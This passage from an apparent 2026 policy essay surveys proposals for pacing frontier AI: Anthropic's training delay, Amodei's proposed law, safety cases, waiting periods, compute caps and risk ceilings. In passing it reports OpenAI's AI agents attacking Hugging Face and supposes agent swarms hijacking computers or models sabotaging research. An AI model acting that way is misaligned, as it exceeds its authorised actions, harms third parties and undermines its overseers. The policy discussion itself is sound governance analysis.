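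An incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese company the way OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. The channel might also lead to more ambitious agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later, but they did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972.

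## Pacing as a form of caution

While the American and Chinese governments talked in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January to allow time to improve them. This precaution also slowed research, as happens whenever a developer waits to train a stronger model until its safeguards are ready.

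Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats developers' caution and slowing research as parts of one effort. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three abilities that people need to develop advanced AI safely: making new capabilities safe, judging how dangerous the next advance would be, and holding back when necessary. A developer that lacks the first two can stay safe only by holding back.

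Some forms of caution don't slow capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that gives safety research more computing power, mostly in the early months, by taking it from customers rather than from capability research. New capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, given the same limit on what customers lose. If the model is right, developers could substantially reduce the risk without slowing capability research, although few people would consider a 51 percent risk acceptable.

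When caution requires slowing down, much of the disagreement is about who should decide, what should trigger the decision and how long the slowdown should last.

### Amodei's plan and the proposed law

In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but with greater abilities, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

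1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law would otherwise prevent this.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls.

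Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Without the evaluators, competitors would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

In November Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles, most of which Lifland quotes. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A waiting period would limit how soon a company could use a new model to improve later ones. Under the fifth principle, pacing, Amodei favours blocking models above certain capability thresholds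 unless safety and security have improved to match.

Because this law would cover training and internal use, it would apply to accidents like the one at OpenAI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says the law should be a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through a lack of reasonable care. But Amodei does not think liability is enough to ensure safety.

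Amodei still rejects a general pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. Yet his proposed law would amount to a pause for a company whose next training run the government had blocked. The main difference is that under his law development continues unless an official finds a reason to stop it, whereas campaigners for a pause want it to stop until someone shows that it is safe.

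### What the companies have done

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capability research. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, though this delays deployment rather than research.

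As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. It may lengthen this period later. A few weeks earlier, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later training phases, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a trick. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, and embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking the original schedule.

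OpenAI considers pacing worth its cost, and had already accepted some of that cost in its two-week training pause.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, which could fill a gap in Anthropic's approach. Anthropic alone decided what its "higher standard" required and will judge whether it has met that standard. But a shared standard would do little unless someone could stop a company that failed to meet it. Google DeepMind also has reasons not to slow down. The day before Amodei's November essay, it credited self-improvement for the latest Gemini model's leap in ability, according to Constantin.

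A company could also pause alone without giving up the race for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one laboratory stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving, a safety researcher, warns that companies may struggle to commit in advance to pausing if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. A company that has already stopped gives those rivals something to observe. But it would still have to decide how long to wait for them, and it would lose part of its lead each week.

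### Safety cases

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it easy to support but hard to evaluate. The main proposals differ in what they limit and in whether the limit depends on evidence of danger.

A safety case makes progress conditional on such evidence. Before a model goes into use, its developer must present a persuasive argument that people can keep it under control and that it won't do damage. Outside auditors examine the argument, and if they find it unconvincing, the company stops development until it has answered their concerns. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a related scheme, in which a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause, and other developers would pause related work.

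The auditors need to see the test results, the safeguards and how the company trained the model. They also have to make sure a company they have told to stop isn't continuing on other computers. In principle, using auditors is the most efficient way to set the pace, because a company with good safeguards loses little time.

Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that the policy would fail in practice. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to approve. Dangerous models might then go ahead with official approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, and a company might avoid tests that could produce awkward results. Westover concedes that the policy could also hold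 a safe model back for too long.

Even perfect auditors might act too late. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company that needs six months to secure its computers against foreign spies has to start at least six months before it has a model that would be dangerous if stolen. Stolen algorithms can also help someone else build a dangerous model, even if the company never builds one.

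This is a strong argument against relying on safety cases alone, but a weaker one against requiring them alongside other limits, because a company may discover that it doesn't know why its model is safe when it has to write the reasons down.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows recursive self-improvement because the company has to keep using an older model for its research, so each generation of AI takes longer to contribute to the next. The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it can sabotage research or influence how its successor behaves.

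An inspector has to know which model is doing each research job inside the company. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says the inspector also has to check that the company isn't getting research help from a model it has released to customers or from another company's model. A restricted model running on undeclared chips would defeat the rule.

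The rule could also fail because Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might release a long series of small improvements, none significant by itself, and never have to wait. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one from 60 or 90 days earlier, but it would need reliable measurements of capability.

### Caps on research computing

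*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that, from January 2027, companies spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on capability research. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64 percent to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research, and the rest goes to safeguards or sits idle. To show that it is complying, each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

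If the company's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the cap would restore its research computing to the original level after

6 × log₂(64/15) = 12.6 months.

This fits Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by a year. It also shows that a cap fixed at one percentage loses its effect as companies buy more chips. To keep slowing research, regulators would have to lower the cap or limit the number of chips.

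The inspector's hardest task is distinguishing safety research from capability research, because a method for making models follow instructions more reliably may make them both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, which prevents some cheating but also limits useful safety work. A company could also cheat by hiding chips or running experiments on rented ones.

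In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the rule allowed.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures Project researchers Lifland and Dean (2026) consider a cap about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more lasting benefits. If one were much easier politically, they would support that one.

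### A ceiling on assessed risk

The most ambitious proposal is to limit the danger itself. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a maximum. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of less than a 1 percent existential risk per month. A company could meet this limit by moving slowly, for example, or by adopting a safer kind of algorithm that needed ten times as much computing power. None of the other rules would reward it for choosing the safer algorithm.

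The assessors would have to observe how capable the models are, how well the company secures and monitors them, and what work the models do. They would then have to turn these observations into a probability that nobody can check against experience. If one firm estimated the risk at 0.5 percent and another at 3 percent, a company allowed to choose its own assessor would have an incentive to hire the first. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that, because risk assessment is subjective, this policy would be more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than simpler policies would be.

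A monthly limit doesn't settle how much risk society takes in total, as Gan's model also shows. At the limit in the example, the risk over a year would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)^12, or about 11 percent.

Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with simpler measures while assessors learned their work. They suggest a temporary pause first. Companies would then have to either use research models at least nine months old or devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers (perhaps 70 percent) and safety research (perhaps 25 percent), which would leave only 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so that they couldn't secretly use that work to get ahead.

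### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several of these measures would delay advanced AI. "Full automation" in the table means that AI matches the best human AI researchers and can do all their work.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
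| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for the training delay and the waiting periods are medians, while the estimate for the cap is rougher. Lifland says the forecasts for the 60–90 day wait are highly uncertain and generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The measures also have different end points, so the table can't provide a precise ranking.

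A six-week training delay has little effect because engineers keep improving their algorithms and data while they wait, and they can use these improvements when training begins. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12 percent less computation. A 90-day run would then take only 79 days on the same chips, so the company would recover 11 of the 42 days it lost.

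The company also loses the new model's help with research for up to six weeks. This matters only as much as the new model is better than the old one. Suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster. Over six weeks, the company would lose

42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days

of progress. That is an invented figure, but it shows how a delay of several weeks can shrink to a few days. A waiting period of 14 days can achieve more because it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more.

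Lifland calls the improvements that accumulate during a training delay a "software overhang". A foreign government could steal the unused algorithms during the delay, and capability may jump when the training run starts. He therefore argues that regulators should slow research as well as training.

The AI Futures Project favours much stronger measures than Anthropic's, and its low estimate for the training delay supports that view. But the reasoning behind the estimate is sound, and the same forecasters speak well of the 14-day wait. The estimate measures only time, however, and Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. If it succeeds, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

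### The case for a longer pause

Lifland approves of many of Amodei's principles but thinks they fall far short of what is needed. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment work, but the AI Futures Project doubts researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence that soon. It wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The American government would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

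Amodei's figures support part of this criticism. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If alignment needs an extra year or two, the United States would use up its whole lead and still need more time. He could answer that chip controls will lengthen the lead, and that Chinese companies will also slow down if they have less advanced American models to copy. Both may be true, but his plan seems to need international agreement more than his brief mention of it in the November essay suggests.

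Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about acting without China. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months. As AI takes over more research, extra chips will work like extra researchers, so a country with more chips can recover lost ground. But China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies had equal shares, each would have less than twice China's total. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

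If China refused to negotiate and seemed determined to race, the AI Futures Project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would also try to slow China down, which Westover describes as sabotage. Sabotage between two nuclear powers could start a conflict, and a comparison of this plan with Amodei's should include that risk.

### The case against pacing

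People who trust market forces think pacing is unnecessary, while others fear it would do lasting damage. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the market. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Superintelligence might then never arrive, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate existential risk.

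Katja Grace thinks this fear is misplaced. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people will probably return to AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe, and that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little.

Nuclear power, which is on Grace's own list of delayed technologies, shows that a useful technology can be held back for decades, though even a delay that long isn't permanent. The argument about investment also works best against a complete halt, because a cap on research would free computing power for customers, whose payments might keep investors interested.

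A different objection is that pacing suits the companies that propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself.

Some forms of pacing would protect the leaders. Suppose one company has a million chips and a challenger has 300,000. The challenger can match the leader's research if it devotes half of its chips to research and the leader devotes 15 percent. If a rule caps both at 15 percent, the leader will be able to do more than three times as much research as the challenger. Regulators could apply a looser cap to smaller companies, but those companies might then become the most dangerous ones.

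Anthropic's training delay is harder to explain as self-interest, because it applies only to Anthropic and competitors can use the time. Amodei's proposed law would also give government the final decision, which answers part of Karpf's complaint, but most of the world would still have no say. *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues, in reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, that governance of such large risks can't stop at one group of countries. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Countries without frontier companies could then help set the rules, but inspectors would still need permission from the United States and China to enter most of the data centres that matter.
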